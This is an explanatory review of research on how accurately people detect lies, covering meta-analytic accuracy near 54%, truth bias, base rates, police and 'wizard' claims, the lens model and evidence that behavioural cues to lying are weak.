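# How well people detect lies, and whether questioning the speaker helps

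## What does a lie-detection experiment measure?

Lie detection is the task of deciding whether a speaker is telling the truth. Psychologists have studied how well people do this after a brief encounter with a stranger, without a polygraph or other instrument. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, gathered 206 reports of such experiments, the oldest from 1941. Researchers use the word "lie" fairly narrowly. The communication scholar Timothy Levine (2014) defines it as an outright falsehood that the teller knows to be false and does not signal as false to the listener. By this definition, a witness who misremembers the colour of a car is not lying, and neither is an actor on a stage.

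Police officers rely on their own ability to spot lies when they decide, during an interview, whether to keep suspecting the person. Courts in the United States leave the truthfulness of witnesses to the jury, and Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". If strangers cannot judge honesty from demeanour, jurors cannot carry out this instruction. More recently, some researchers have proposed supervising AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. This method rests partly on the premise that a lie is harder to sustain under challenge than the truth.

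### The standard experiment

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) followed the usual steps in *I Told You So!*. They first recruited senders, the people who make the true and false statements. They used fourteen acquaintances of the research assistants so that they could verify which stories were true. On camera, each sender described a bad experience from their own life, such as an accident or a crime, and an invented one as if it had happened to them. An interviewer, heard but not seen, asked the same open questions each time about what happened, how the sender felt and what they did. This produced 28 statements, half of them lies, averaging about a minute and a half.

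The team then recruited 246 judges, who took part online. A computer drew eight statements for each judge, four true and four false, each from a different sender. Some judges watched the video, some heard only the sound and some read a transcript. After each statement, the judge rated its credibility from 1 to 10 and then had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive". The judges could not question the senders. Researchers call such judges observers.

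An experiment with 246 judges is larger than most. In the typical study Bond and DePaulo found, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, one from each of 16 senders. The statements lasted about 52 seconds and were usually on video with sound. Most judges were college students. Bond and DePaulo counted 384 separate groups of judges, and the sender was talking to the judge in only 33 of them.

Researchers differ over how a sender should come to lie. Usually the experimenter assigns the lie. The experiments in *Can you spot a liar?* used twenty videos from Levine's laboratory in which the senders had made their own choice. The experimenter had left each sender with a partner and an unguarded answer sheet, and an interviewer then asked whether they had cheated. The partner secretly worked for the researchers, so the researchers knew who had cheated. Senders who cheated and denied it were therefore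 lying without being told to. However, people who choose to cheat may differ from those who do not in ways unrelated to lying, a problem that random assignment avoids.

### Accuracy, truth bias and base rate

Accuracy is the percentage of statements that a judge classifies correctly. When half the statements are lies, someone who tosses a coin will be right 50% of the time on average. Researchers compare judges' accuracy with this chance level, and untrained people usually score about 54%.

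Someone who believes every speaker and judges ten true statements and ten lies will score 50%, getting every truth right and every lie wrong. Someone who distrusts every speaker will also score 50%, by getting only the lies right. The overall score doesn't distinguish these two judges, so careful researchers report accuracy on truths and on lies separately.

Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements true than really are. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes the common way to compute it. The researcher adds up a judge's answers, counting each "true" as +1 and each "lie" as −1. A judge who answers "true" fourteen times and "lie" six times scores +8, and is truth-biased if only half the statements were true.

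Judges who tend to answer "truthful" will be right about many truths even if they cannot tell truths from lies. Bogaard and colleagues' judges classified 59% of the truths correctly but only 38% of the lies. They therefore believed slightly more of the lies (62%) than of the truths, and their overall accuracy was about 49%.

The base rate of lies, meaning the share of statements in a setting that are lies, also moves the overall score. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, an online summary of his research, gives the arithmetic, which he and Hee Sun Park published as a probability model:

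accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

A judge who is right about 70% of truths and 40% of lies scores 55% when half the statements are true. She scores 67% if nine statements in ten are true and 43% if only one in ten is, though her ability has not changed. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Serota, Park and colleagues (2014) varied the base rate in three experiments and found that accuracy changed with it in a straight line, as the formula predicts, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

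Of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, 343 judged statements of which exactly half were lies. Lies are probably a much smaller share of what people hear in everyday life, since Levine's surveys suggest that most people seldom lie and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. If the judge described earlier, who is right about 70% of truths and 40% of lies, hears a hundred statements of which ten are lies, she will be right about 67 of them. But she will call 31 statements lies, and 27 of those will be true.

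Zloteanu and Vuorre have a further objection to percentages, which is that they mix skill with willingness to accuse. Imagine an even-handed judge who is right about 60% of truths and 60% of lies, and a cautious judge who is right about 90% of truths and 30% of lies. Both score 60% on an even mixture. Yet when the cautious judge says "lie" he is right three times in four, and the even-handed judge only three times in five. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates ability from caution. Its measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"):

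d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The even-handed judge has a d′ of about 0.51 and the cautious judge about 0.76. The criterion separately measures how strong an impression of deceit a judge needs before saying "lie".

How much the choice of measure matters in practice is debatable. Bond and DePaulo computed both measures for 207 groups of judges and found that they were almost perfectly correlated (.988), so the choice makes little difference when comparing the averages of ordinary experiments. Zloteanu and Vuorre accept that the two usually agree but deny that they are interchangeable. Their warning seems most relevant when a training course or a style of interview makes judges more suspicious, because accuracy on lies then rises even if the judges are no better at telling lies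 from truths.

Senders are a source of error too. Some people seem shifty and others honest, whatever they say. If an experiment has only a few senders, one shifty-looking liar can raise the score of every judge who sees him, and adding more judges doesn't correct this. Bogaard and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by recording a truth and a lie from every sender, but their 14 senders are still a small sample.

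### Effect size and meta-analysis

Many results in this field are differences in behaviour, which researchers usually express as an effect size, d (distinct from d′). This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose that liars pause eight times a minute on average and truth tellers six times, with a standard deviation of four in both groups. Then d = (8 − 6) / 4 = 0.5. If the pauses follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap so much that a rule labelling everyone above seven pauses a liar is right only about 60% of the time. Bond and DePaulo cite benchmarks drawn from 474 areas of social psychology, in which a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.4 as medium and 0.6 as large.

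Researchers also use d to describe how well judges do, but d can be misleading when used this way. Suppose judges call 60% of truths true and 50% of lies true, and the standard deviation among judges is 25 percentage points. The 10-point difference gives a d of 0.4, a medium effect by those benchmarks, but accuracy is only 55%. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements, describes human lie detection as "both poor in an absolute sense and, statistically, substantially better than chance". Knowing that a method has a "medium" or "large" effect is therefore not enough to tell how often its users are wrong.

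A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies statistically, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. If 20 judges in one study average 60% and 180 judges in another average 53%, the simple mean is 56.5%, but the mean weighted by the number of judges is 53.7%. The pooled figure also depends on which studies and judges are included. Bond and DePaulo excluded judges who had received training and judges who already knew the senders, and they included 73 unpublished reports. Unpublished reports matter because journals tend to prefer striking results, so a pool of published studies alone is likely to give an exaggerated figure. In this field, two teams have pooled much the same experiments under different rules and reached different conclusions.

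### Cues, formulas and judges

A cue is anything in a sender's behaviour or words that differs, on average, between lies and truths. In the invented example above, pausing is a cue with a d of 0.5. To find cues, researchers have coders count or rate particular behaviours in the recordings, then compare the liars with the truth tellers. The coders do not need to judge whether anyone is lying.

A researcher who has coded several cues can combine them in a statistical formula that classifies each statement as a lie or the truth. The percentage it classifies correctly is also called accuracy, which has caused much confusion. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples of senders for whom researchers had made such a prediction from two or more cues, and found that the formulas were right nearly 70% of the time. Hartwig and Bond distinguish this figure from the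 accuracy of human judges because behaviour might contain enough information to expose many lies even if observers use it poorly. A formula also has advantages over a juror, because coders can replay a recording as often as they like and researchers usually set the formula's weights using statements they already know to be true or false.

Recordings can contain a cue to lying that observers don't use, as in this invented example. Researchers record 100 accounts, 50 of them lies, and coders count how often each speaker goes back to correct a detail. Truth tellers do so three times on average and liars twice, so the number of corrections is a cue. A formula that labels every account with fewer than three corrections a lie classifies 60 of the 100 correctly. Observers then hear the same accounts and judge them only by how nervous the speaker sounds, which in these recordings is unrelated to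 lying. They classify 50 correctly.

Real judges may do worse with this cue by taking it as a sign of the opposite. Before showing any statements, Bogaard and colleagues asked their judges about 17 features of speech. Earlier research suggests that liars make fewer spontaneous corrections than truth tellers, but 60% of the judges thought liars make more, and only 15% thought they make fewer. Liars also tend to give less detail, but the judges were split on this, with 35% answering "less" and 37% "more". These are questionnaire answers, however, and may not reflect what sways people when they hear a story.

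A lie-detection method can look far more accurate than it is when researchers mistake a formula's performance for a person's. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which courts in many countries admit, an evaluator checks a statement for features thought to mark real experience, such as unexpected complications or admissions of poor memory. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report an estimate that researchers overstated the technique's accuracy by about 12 percentage points because they confused the best accuracy a statistical formula could achieve with what human evaluators achieve. That would lower the figure from around 70% to 58%.

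Critics have long argued that these laboratory figures may not apply in a police station, because a student who lies on instruction, with nothing to lose, will not give himself away as a frightened suspect would. Hartwig and Bond compared samples by the senders' motivation, the presence of strong emotion and whether the senders were students, and found that the accuracy of the formulas stayed about the same. This weakens the objection for the cues, but it doesn't show how well human judges do when the stakes are high. Brennen and Magnussen raise a different problem, especially for studies that train judges to use particular cues. A judge who works through a series of statements gradually learns what counts as long or detailed within that series, whereas a detective often has a single statement and nothing to compare it with. They suggest reanalysing the training studies using only each judge's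 first decision, which might well show lower accuracy.

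## How accurately do people detect lies without help?

Earlier reviews of 10 and 39 experiments put the average accuracy of untrained judges at about 57%. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review covered 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 senders. In 292 groups, judges had to call every statement either a truth or a lie, and on average they were right 53.98% of the time. Where researchers reported truths and lies separately, judges correctly classified 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies.

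Average scores for single groups ran from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme averages came mostly from groups that made few judgements, as one would expect if luck produced them. In a 1986 experiment by DePaulo and Pfeiffer, 161 judges assessed 64 statements each, more than 10,000 judgements in all, and scored 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo estimated that luck in which judges a study recruited accounts for about 45% of the variance between studies. After they removed it, the standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points, so circumstances do make some difference, but in about two thirds of studies the true figure probably lies between 49% and 59%. Journals' preference for striking results does not seem to have inflated the average, which was 53.2% in published studies and 53.8% in unpublished ones.

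Researchers still use the figure of 54% accuracy, which Bogaard and colleagues gave as the established result in January 2026. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in the light of Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. It deals mainly with the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, and with the practice of showing judges equal numbers of both. These issues matter outside the laboratory, because what the 54% means there depends heavily on how common lies are.

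### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

Bond and DePaulo also calculated an effect size (d) of about 0.40 across all 384 groups, including those that rated honesty on a scale. That is larger than 60% of the effects in the 474 areas of social psychology that they used for comparison, so they argued that the ability is not trivial.

An accuracy of 54% is compatible with a d of this size. Judges called 61.3% of truths and 52.4% of lies true, a gap of 9 percentage points. The standard deviation among judges must be about 22 points for that gap to give a d of 0.40. Much of this spread arises because the tests are short. Someone who hears only eight truths and has an even chance of believing each will usually believe between two and six of them, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 18 points. If every judge heard eighty truths and eighty lies, chance would contribute less than 6 points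 and d would be much larger, but judges would not detect a larger share of the lies. The d of 0.40 is good evidence that judges have some ability to detect lies, but anyone who has to act on a judge's verdict needs to know how often the verdict is right.

This depends on the base rate. Suppose a judge with Bond and DePaulo's average rates hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. She calls 48 of the lies lies, and also 348 of the 900 truths. Of her 396 accusations, only 48 are correct, or 12%. The same arithmetic for three base rates gives:

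| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy | Chance that a statement judged a lie is one | Chance that a statement judged true is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 53.9% |
| 90% | 48.9% | 91.7% | 11.5% |

In each row, the judge's accusation raises the probability of a lie only slightly above the base rate. If one statement in ten is a lie, her accusation raises the probability from 10% to 12%. If nine in ten are lies, it raises the probability from 90% to just under 92%. A person who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time in the first case, compared with 60% for the judge.

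The calculation assumes that she catches the same share of lies however common they are. Bond and DePaulo doubted that this holds in real life. They argued that people have some idea of how much lying to expect in a given place, and that liars who can choose where to lie will go where people are trusting.

*Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports a game experiment in which most moves were honest. Participants faced about 15 lies each, caught 36% of them and wrongly suspected 15% of the honest moves. Their d′, a measure of how well they told lies from honest moves, averaged 0.77, about three times the 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's pool. They still made an average of 6.7 false accusations and only 5.4 correct ones.

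### What changes accuracy and what does not

Hearing the speaker makes the clearest difference to accuracy. Across studies, judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who heard only the voice scored 53.0%, and those who had both sound and video scored 54.0%. In fifty experiments that varied the medium directly, accuracy was also lower with silent video than with transcripts, sound alone or video with sound (d = −0.44 against video with sound). The other three did not differ reliably from one another, so seeing the speaker adds little to knowing what was said. This gives reason to question the American instruction that tells jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

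The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, whose 1969 article shaped the study of nonverbal lying, predicted that the body would give a liar away more than the face, because people control their faces better. Bond and DePaulo found that judges could not tell truths from lies when they saw only the face or only the body. But only nine groups of judges had seen the body alone, so Bond and DePaulo considered the prediction about the body largely untested.

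The senders' motivation made little difference to accuracy. In 20 studies that deliberately varied motivation, the lies of motivated senders were slightly easier to tell from truths (d = 0.17). But when Bond and DePaulo compared different studies, accuracy was 53.4% with unmotivated senders and 53.9% with motivated ones.

Motivation had a clearer effect on whether speakers were believed. Judges called 57% of statements true when the speakers had no special motivation and 53% when they did. The drop was larger on silent video, from 54% to 47%, and there was no reliable drop on sound alone. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, and that someone afraid of being disbelieved comes to look that way whether or not he is lying. If they are right, an innocent suspect with much to lose is at a disadvantage in front of anyone who judges by appearance.

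People detect lies slightly better when they have seen the speaker before. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker talk were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who had not. This familiarity was very limited, since judge and speaker were strangers before the experiment. Across studies, judges were also slightly more likely to believe a speaker they had seen before (58% of statements against 56%). Lies that speakers had time to prepare were slightly harder to spot, and judges who talked with the speaker did no better than judges who only watched.

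### Police officers and high-stakes lies

People whose work brings them into contact with liars appear to be no better than others at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's pool included 2,842 such professionals, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. The fairest comparison comes from 19 studies in which professionals and others judged the same statements. The difference was d = −0.025, very slightly in favour of the non-professionals and indistinguishable from zero. Across all studies, professionals scored 54.5% and others 53.3%, but most of this gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences in the experiments. Professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for others.

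Laboratory tests may be unfair to police, because most laboratory lies are trivial and detectives are used to suspects with a great deal to lose. *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, which covers 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries, partly supports this objection. Officers did better when the lies mattered personally to the person telling them or carried a substantial reward or punishment. Similar results have come up repeatedly. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who has worked extensively with police, gave 35 officers four tests drawn from interviews with liars and truth tellers, and they were right 70% of the time, according to Science News' *Deception Detection*.

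The officers' 70 per cent accuracy is far above the usual range, but the lies could have been easier to detect, rather than the officers more skilled. Vrij thought so, telling Science News that "more is at stake, and that gives the lies away more". The laboratory participants his officers outperformed had judged different lies, so testing the two explanations requires civilians to watch the same recordings. For police interviews, this is often impossible because researchers are not allowed to show the recordings to outsiders.

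*High stakes lies* reports an experiment in which 70 police officers and 37 other people watched 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in a real situation where the stakes were extremely high. The officers were right 72% of the time and the others 68%. Being a police officer therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement over 54%. The majority judgment was right for 92% of the videos, or about 33 of the 36.

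Bond and DePaulo had warned against making much of such results. They said that researchers who correct a flaw in everyone else's method occasionally find accuracy of about 70%, but only on a test with few statements or for some of the judges. They listed experiments on high-stakes lies, including the lies of murderers, that had produced rates within a few points of 50%. Lucky guessing by the judges cannot explain the result of *High stakes lies*, since 107 people watching 36 videos make nearly 4,000 judgements. The choice of videos might explain it, because with only 36, a few transparent liars could raise everyone's score. In real cases, people are also not assigned at random to lie, so the liars may differ from the truth tellers in other ways that judges can notice. The high-stakes results are still the best evidence that accuracy is above 54% for some lies, but they give much less support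 to the idea that the police have a special skill.

### Are a few people gifted lie detectors?

A few people could be nearly always right even though the average is 54%. In 2004 the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed to have found 29 such people, whom they called "wizards", among about 12,000 professionals. To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on two of three tests on which average scores are close to 50%.

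Critics, including Charles Bond, answered that luck could produce as many wizards. Suppose, for example, that each test has ten statements and everybody has a true accuracy of 54%. About 9% of people will get eight or more right on any one test, and about 2% will do so on at least two tests out of three. If a thousand people take all three tests, about 22 will look like wizards although none has any special ability. The number of wizards expected from luck therefore depends on how many of the 12,000 took every test. The critics had to estimate this number because O'Sullivan and Ekman had invited people to the later tests based on the scores they reported from an earlier one.

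Those who believe in wizards have a good reply to this. They have tested thousands of college students and found no wizards, but if luck explained the wizards' scores, students should get such scores as often as police officers do. The strength of this reply again depends on how many of those students went on to the later tests.

Charles Bond's *A few can catch a liar, sometimes* (2008) published information that Ekman and his colleagues had left out of two influential articles on who can catch a liar. In *Scoring and reporting*, Ekman's side complained that Bond had suggested incompetence in one case and suppression of data in the other. They also objected that he relied on a "tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had once tried to publish, which they said he had kept for more than a decade and cited without their permission. The exchange concerns how the team scored and reported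 its tests, and it leaves open whether the people who did best on them would do as well again.

Testing the same people repeatedly can show whether some are consistently better at detecting lies. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. When the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, students who scored well in one session tended to score well in the other. When the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts, scores in the two sessions were not significantly related. Students found lies of every kind hard to detect, so even the stable scores with children were not generally high. Vrij's officers did well as a group on his four tests, but none was consistently good or consistently bad, and he told Science News that "nobody is 80 percent overall".

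In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008), a different researcher from Charles Bond, reported two people who seem exceptional. He showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons and picked out two correctional officers for further testing. Both were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment. Two such people would not noticeably change a group's average, and a police force would have to identify them before it could use their ability.

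The broadest evidence on whether some people detect lies better than others comes from Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which pooled results on how much judges differ. Luck makes these differences hard to measure. If every judge in a group has a true accuracy of 54% and assesses 16 statements, about one in six will get 11 or more right, so real differences in ability have to produce a wider spread than chance alone would. Bond and DePaulo concluded that judges barely differ in ability after allowing for chance, though they differ more in how readily they believe people. O'Sullivan criticized the analysis, as did Pigott and Wu, and Bond and DePaulo replied in the same issue of the journal.

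They found larger differences among the senders. Some people are easy to read and others are not, and some seem honest or dishonest whatever they say. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a person's apparent credibility strongly affects whether judges call him a liar, and earlier research had found that baby-faced people seem credible. This makes gifted judges harder to recognise, because a high score on one set of videos may simply mean that the liars in it happened to look like liars. It also seems unlikely that many gifted judges exist if liars and truth tellers behave as similarly as *Why do lie-catchers fail?* concludes.

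### Strangers and snap judgements

People who judged lovers or long-term acquaintances were also within a few points of 50% accuracy, contrary to the common objection that people read those they know better than strangers. These results come from separate experiments that Bond and DePaulo cite but left out of their own averages. Knowing the speaker gives a judge more to compare a statement with, but it also makes the judge reluctant to call the statement a lie, since that implies the speaker is a liar. The two effects may cancel out.

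Experiments also make people decide whether each statement is true, which they rarely do in ordinary conversation. Bond and DePaulo therefore thought that their figure of 56% for statements judged true probably understates how trusting people are. Judges in an experiment also know that some speakers are lying and are looking for them, which should make them more suspicious than usual. But suspicion does not seem to improve overall accuracy. Across studies, judges who caught more of the lies tended to judge fewer of the truths correctly (r = −0.53), which Bond and DePaulo attributed mainly to differences in suspicion rather than skill.

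A fair objection to these experiments is that judges must decide on the spot, with no chance to make enquiries. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. People outside the laboratory also know something about motives. Jurors, for example, discount an expert's testimony when they learn that he received a fee. Experimenters deliberately remove this information so that only speech and behaviour remain, and they often require everyone to lie, including people who hardly ever would. The average accuracy of 54% therefore measures what people can tell from watching and listening to a stranger for a minute or so, not how often they eventually discover a lie.

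## Do people fail because they use the wrong cues or because there are few to use?

Psychologists have offered two explanations for the average accuracy of 54%. One is that people watch a speaker's eyes and hands, which reveal little, and overlook more useful cues. The other is that liars and truth tellers behave so much alike that there is little to notice. Training could help if judges use the wrong cues, but it will do little if there are few cues to use. In that case, an interviewer would have to get liars to behave differently from truth tellers.

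The idea that people use the wrong cues comes largely from surveys. In a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was about the speaker's gaze, although liars do not look away more than truth tellers. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond pointed out that such surveys show only which cues people say they use. They instead examined which behaviours went with judges' verdicts of "lie".

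### The lens model

Their method came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought people perceive the world by guessing from uncertain signs. A doctor, for example, has to infer cancer from symptoms that are only loosely connected with it. In Brunswik's lens model, the fact (the cancer, or the lie) is on one side and the judgement is on the other, with the cues between them like a lens.

Each cue has two correlations, one with whether the speaker is lying and one with whether judges think so. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The amount of detail in a story correlates −.20 with lying, so liars give somewhat less detail. It correlates −.37 with judges' suspicion, so judges tend to disbelieve stories with little detail. They are right about the direction but give detail more weight than its link to lying justifies.

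When there are several cues, the model combines them in one equation:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(verdicts) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and judges' verdicts. R(lying) measures how well a statistical formula can predict from the cues who is lying, and R(verdicts) measures how well a second formula can predict from the same cues whom the judges will call a liar. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. The equation assumes that the variation in lying that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the variation in verdicts that they don't explain.

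If judges use the wrong cues, G will be low. If there are few cues to use, R(lying) will be low, and under this equation accuracy can't exceed R(lying), however well judges use the cues.

### Four meta-analyses

Hartwig and Bond first pooled 153 samples of senders to find out which of 66 cues made judges suspicious. Judges tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (r = .59) or ambivalent (r = .49), and stories that sounded implausible. Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15 with suspicion, while the typical cue had one of .25, ignoring the sign. Judges tended to suspect people who averted their gaze (r = .28), but 30 other cues were more strongly correlated with their verdicts. People therefore seem to rely on gaze much less than they say they do.

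The second meta-analysis compared these results with research on how liars actually behave. For 57 cues, Hartwig and Bond had correlations with both lying and judges' suspicion. The two sets were similar (r = .59), so the better a cue indicated lying, the more it tended to sway judges. The correlations differed reliably for 22 cues, and in every case the judges' reaction was stronger than the real difference. Eight of those 22 cues had no reliable relation to lying, but judges never mistook a sign of truthfulness for a sign of deceit. Their main error was overreacting to cues, since the average cue had a correlation of about .09 with lying and .25 with suspicion.

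Because those two sets of results came from different studies, Hartwig and Bond also looked at 25 samples in which researchers had measured both. The agreement was closer still (r = .72), though it ranged from −.68 in one sample to .97 in another. Judges were also more accurate in samples where their cues matched the real ones more closely. Using the wrong cues can therefore make judges less accurate, even if it is not the usual reason they fail.

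In a game described by the University of Edinburgh, listeners do seem to have used the wrong cues. Speakers could lie at will, and researchers coded more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and eyebrow movements. Listeners reacted to the stereotypical signs of lying within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers showed these signs more often when they were telling the truth. Perhaps liars knew the stereotypes and tried to avoid them. This is only one game, however, and Hartwig and Bond's pooled results did not show judges reading cues backwards.

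The last of the four meta-analyses supplied the numbers for the lens equation. Hartwig and Bond found 59 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues, and 30 in which they had predicted verdicts. They calculated G from the other three numbers:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The table compares these values with averages from 249 studies of judgements about other things, in which "the fact" takes the place of lying.

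| | Lie detection | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .21 | .56 |
| How well cues predict the fact | .36 | .80 |
| How well cues predict verdicts | .63 | .81 |
| Match between the two (G) | .93 | .80 |

Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak. They recommended using interviews to increase the differences between liars and truth tellers, rather than teaching judges about cues. One way to do this is to ask diagnostic questions, which liars and truth tellers tend to answer differently.

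The .93 for G is less certain than the other figures because nobody measured it directly. If the unexplained parts of lying and of verdicts are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, G falls to between .73 and .86, about the same as for other judgements. This hardly affects the conclusion. Even if G is only .73, a perfect match between the cues judges use and the cues that indicate lying would raise accuracy from .21 to about .27. If lies were as predictable as what people judged in the other studies, the same judges, with G at .93, would reach about .47.

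### How weak are the cues?

The standard review of cues is a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 120 studies and 158 possible cues. Most of the cues had little or no relation to lying. Liars did not reliably fidget, blush or stumble over their words more than truth tellers. They did speak in a slightly higher voice, have wider pupils, talk for a shorter time and give fewer details, and their stories were slightly less plausible and less logical.

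*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median effect size of d = 0.10 across 88 behavioural cues. At that size, the behaviour of liars and truth tellers overlaps by 96%. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, someone who judged by a typical cue alone would be right about 52% of the time.

In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used existing data and computer simulations to argue that small studies and selective publication may have made many cues look much stronger than they are. Suppose that liars fidget slightly more than truth tellers (d = 0.10), and that many researchers each test 20 liars and 20 truth tellers. In a study of that size, the measured difference is statistically significant only if it is about d = 0.64 or more, which will happen by luck in roughly one study in twenty. If journals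 publish only those studies, readers will think that the cue is more than six times as strong as it is.

Luke's argument applies to single cues, especially those that only a few small studies have examined, and may apply less to combinations of cues. In 2014, Hartwig and Bond pooled formulas that combine cues. They found that lying was as predictable in unpublished studies as in published ones, and that the number of senders made no significant difference to how predictable it was. If small studies had greatly exaggerated the results, their formulas should have appeared more accurate than those from large studies.

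Still, a combination of cues that works in one set of cases may fail in another. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language together predicted with 90% accuracy whether people making emotional appeals in possible murder cases were truthful. The findings did not hold when she tested them on new cases in 2025, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

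### What could judges gain from better use of the cues?

Hartwig and Bond's 2014 results suggest how much information judges leave unused. The formulas' predictions correlated .52 with lying in the statements used to build them, but this figure is too optimistic because a formula partly fits chance patterns in its own data. For new statements, Hartwig and Bond estimated a correlation of .42, which corresponds to 68% accuracy, 14 percentage points above the average human judge. This estimate also attributes more of judges' failure to using the wrong cues than the 2011 calculation did. If .42 replaces .36 in the lens equation, G falls from .93 to about .79.

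Much of the formulas' success came from a single cue. In the 114 samples where Hartwig and Bond could check, the strongest cue in each sample had an average correlation of .43 with lying. But they identified that cue after seeing the results, and a judge would need to know it in advance.

Verschuere and colleagues proposed that, at least for accounts of past events, people should judge an account only by how detailed it is. In their first studies, students wrote down where on campus they had been during the previous 15 minutes. Half were telling the truth, and the others were covering up a mock theft of an exam that they had just carried out. Some participants rated how truthful each statement was, using any cue they liked, and their ratings did not distinguish lies from truths (d = 0.06). Others rated only how detailed each statement was, without knowing that any were lies, and gave the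 true statements much higher ratings (d = 1.11). In a later study, telling participants that their ratings would be used to detect lies made little difference.

The researchers also compared using the single cue with using a combination. In their largest test, with 405 participants, people who judged by detail alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. In another study, four interviewers rated each account for detail and decided on the spot, judging the person truthful if the account scored six or more out of ten. They were right in 35 of 44 cases, or 79%, but with so few interviews the true figure could easily be ten points lower.

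These results are hard to reconcile with the view that judges already use the right cues. Coders had found an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the truthful campus statements and 3.5 in the false ones, so a fairly strong cue was available, but unguided judges did not use it. Verschuere and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people rated statements on 11 cues before reaching a verdict. The participants correctly rated the truthful statements as more detailed, but their verdicts were no better than chance, presumably because they let weaker cues outweigh this one.

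However, detail seems to have been an unusually strong cue in these studies. In the second set of statements, which were interview transcripts, truths and lies differed in detail by d = 0.96. The correlation of −.20 in DePaulo and colleagues' review corresponds to a d of about 0.4, and at that strength a rule based on detail would be right about 58% of the time. The studies also used people who had been told to lie, and truth tellers who were willing and able to describe what they had done. A liar who knows the rule can add details, and an innocent person with a poor memory will fail the test.

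Most attempts to improve lie detection have instead taught people more cues. After September 11, 2001, the United States trained airport security staff to screen passengers for 92 cues, in a 900-million-dollar programme. Verschuere and colleagues say that such training programmes have had limited success. Hartwig and Bond reviewed the experiments on training in 2011 and likewise found small benefits or none. In one of those experiments, by Levine and colleagues, training in made-up cues and training in real ones both slightly improved judges' performance. At least some of the benefit of training may therefore come from making people try harder.

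### Advice from an accurate algorithm

If people failed only because cues are weak, they should do very well once they have a strong one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people each read ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work. Beside each statement was a score from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), presented as the verdict of a lie-detecting algorithm. Participants then gave their own score on the same scale. There was no algorithm. The researchers knew which statements were lies and set the scores to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They told participants how accurate the supposed algorithm was.

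Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of lies a judge would catch against the share of truths he would wrongly call lies, at every possible threshold for calling a statement a lie.

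Participants who received advice from the accurate algorithm reached an AUC of 0.76, below the 0.90 they would have reached by copying it. The advice still helped them, since participants advised by the poor algorithm scored 0.57, which was not reliably different from that algorithm's own 0.54.

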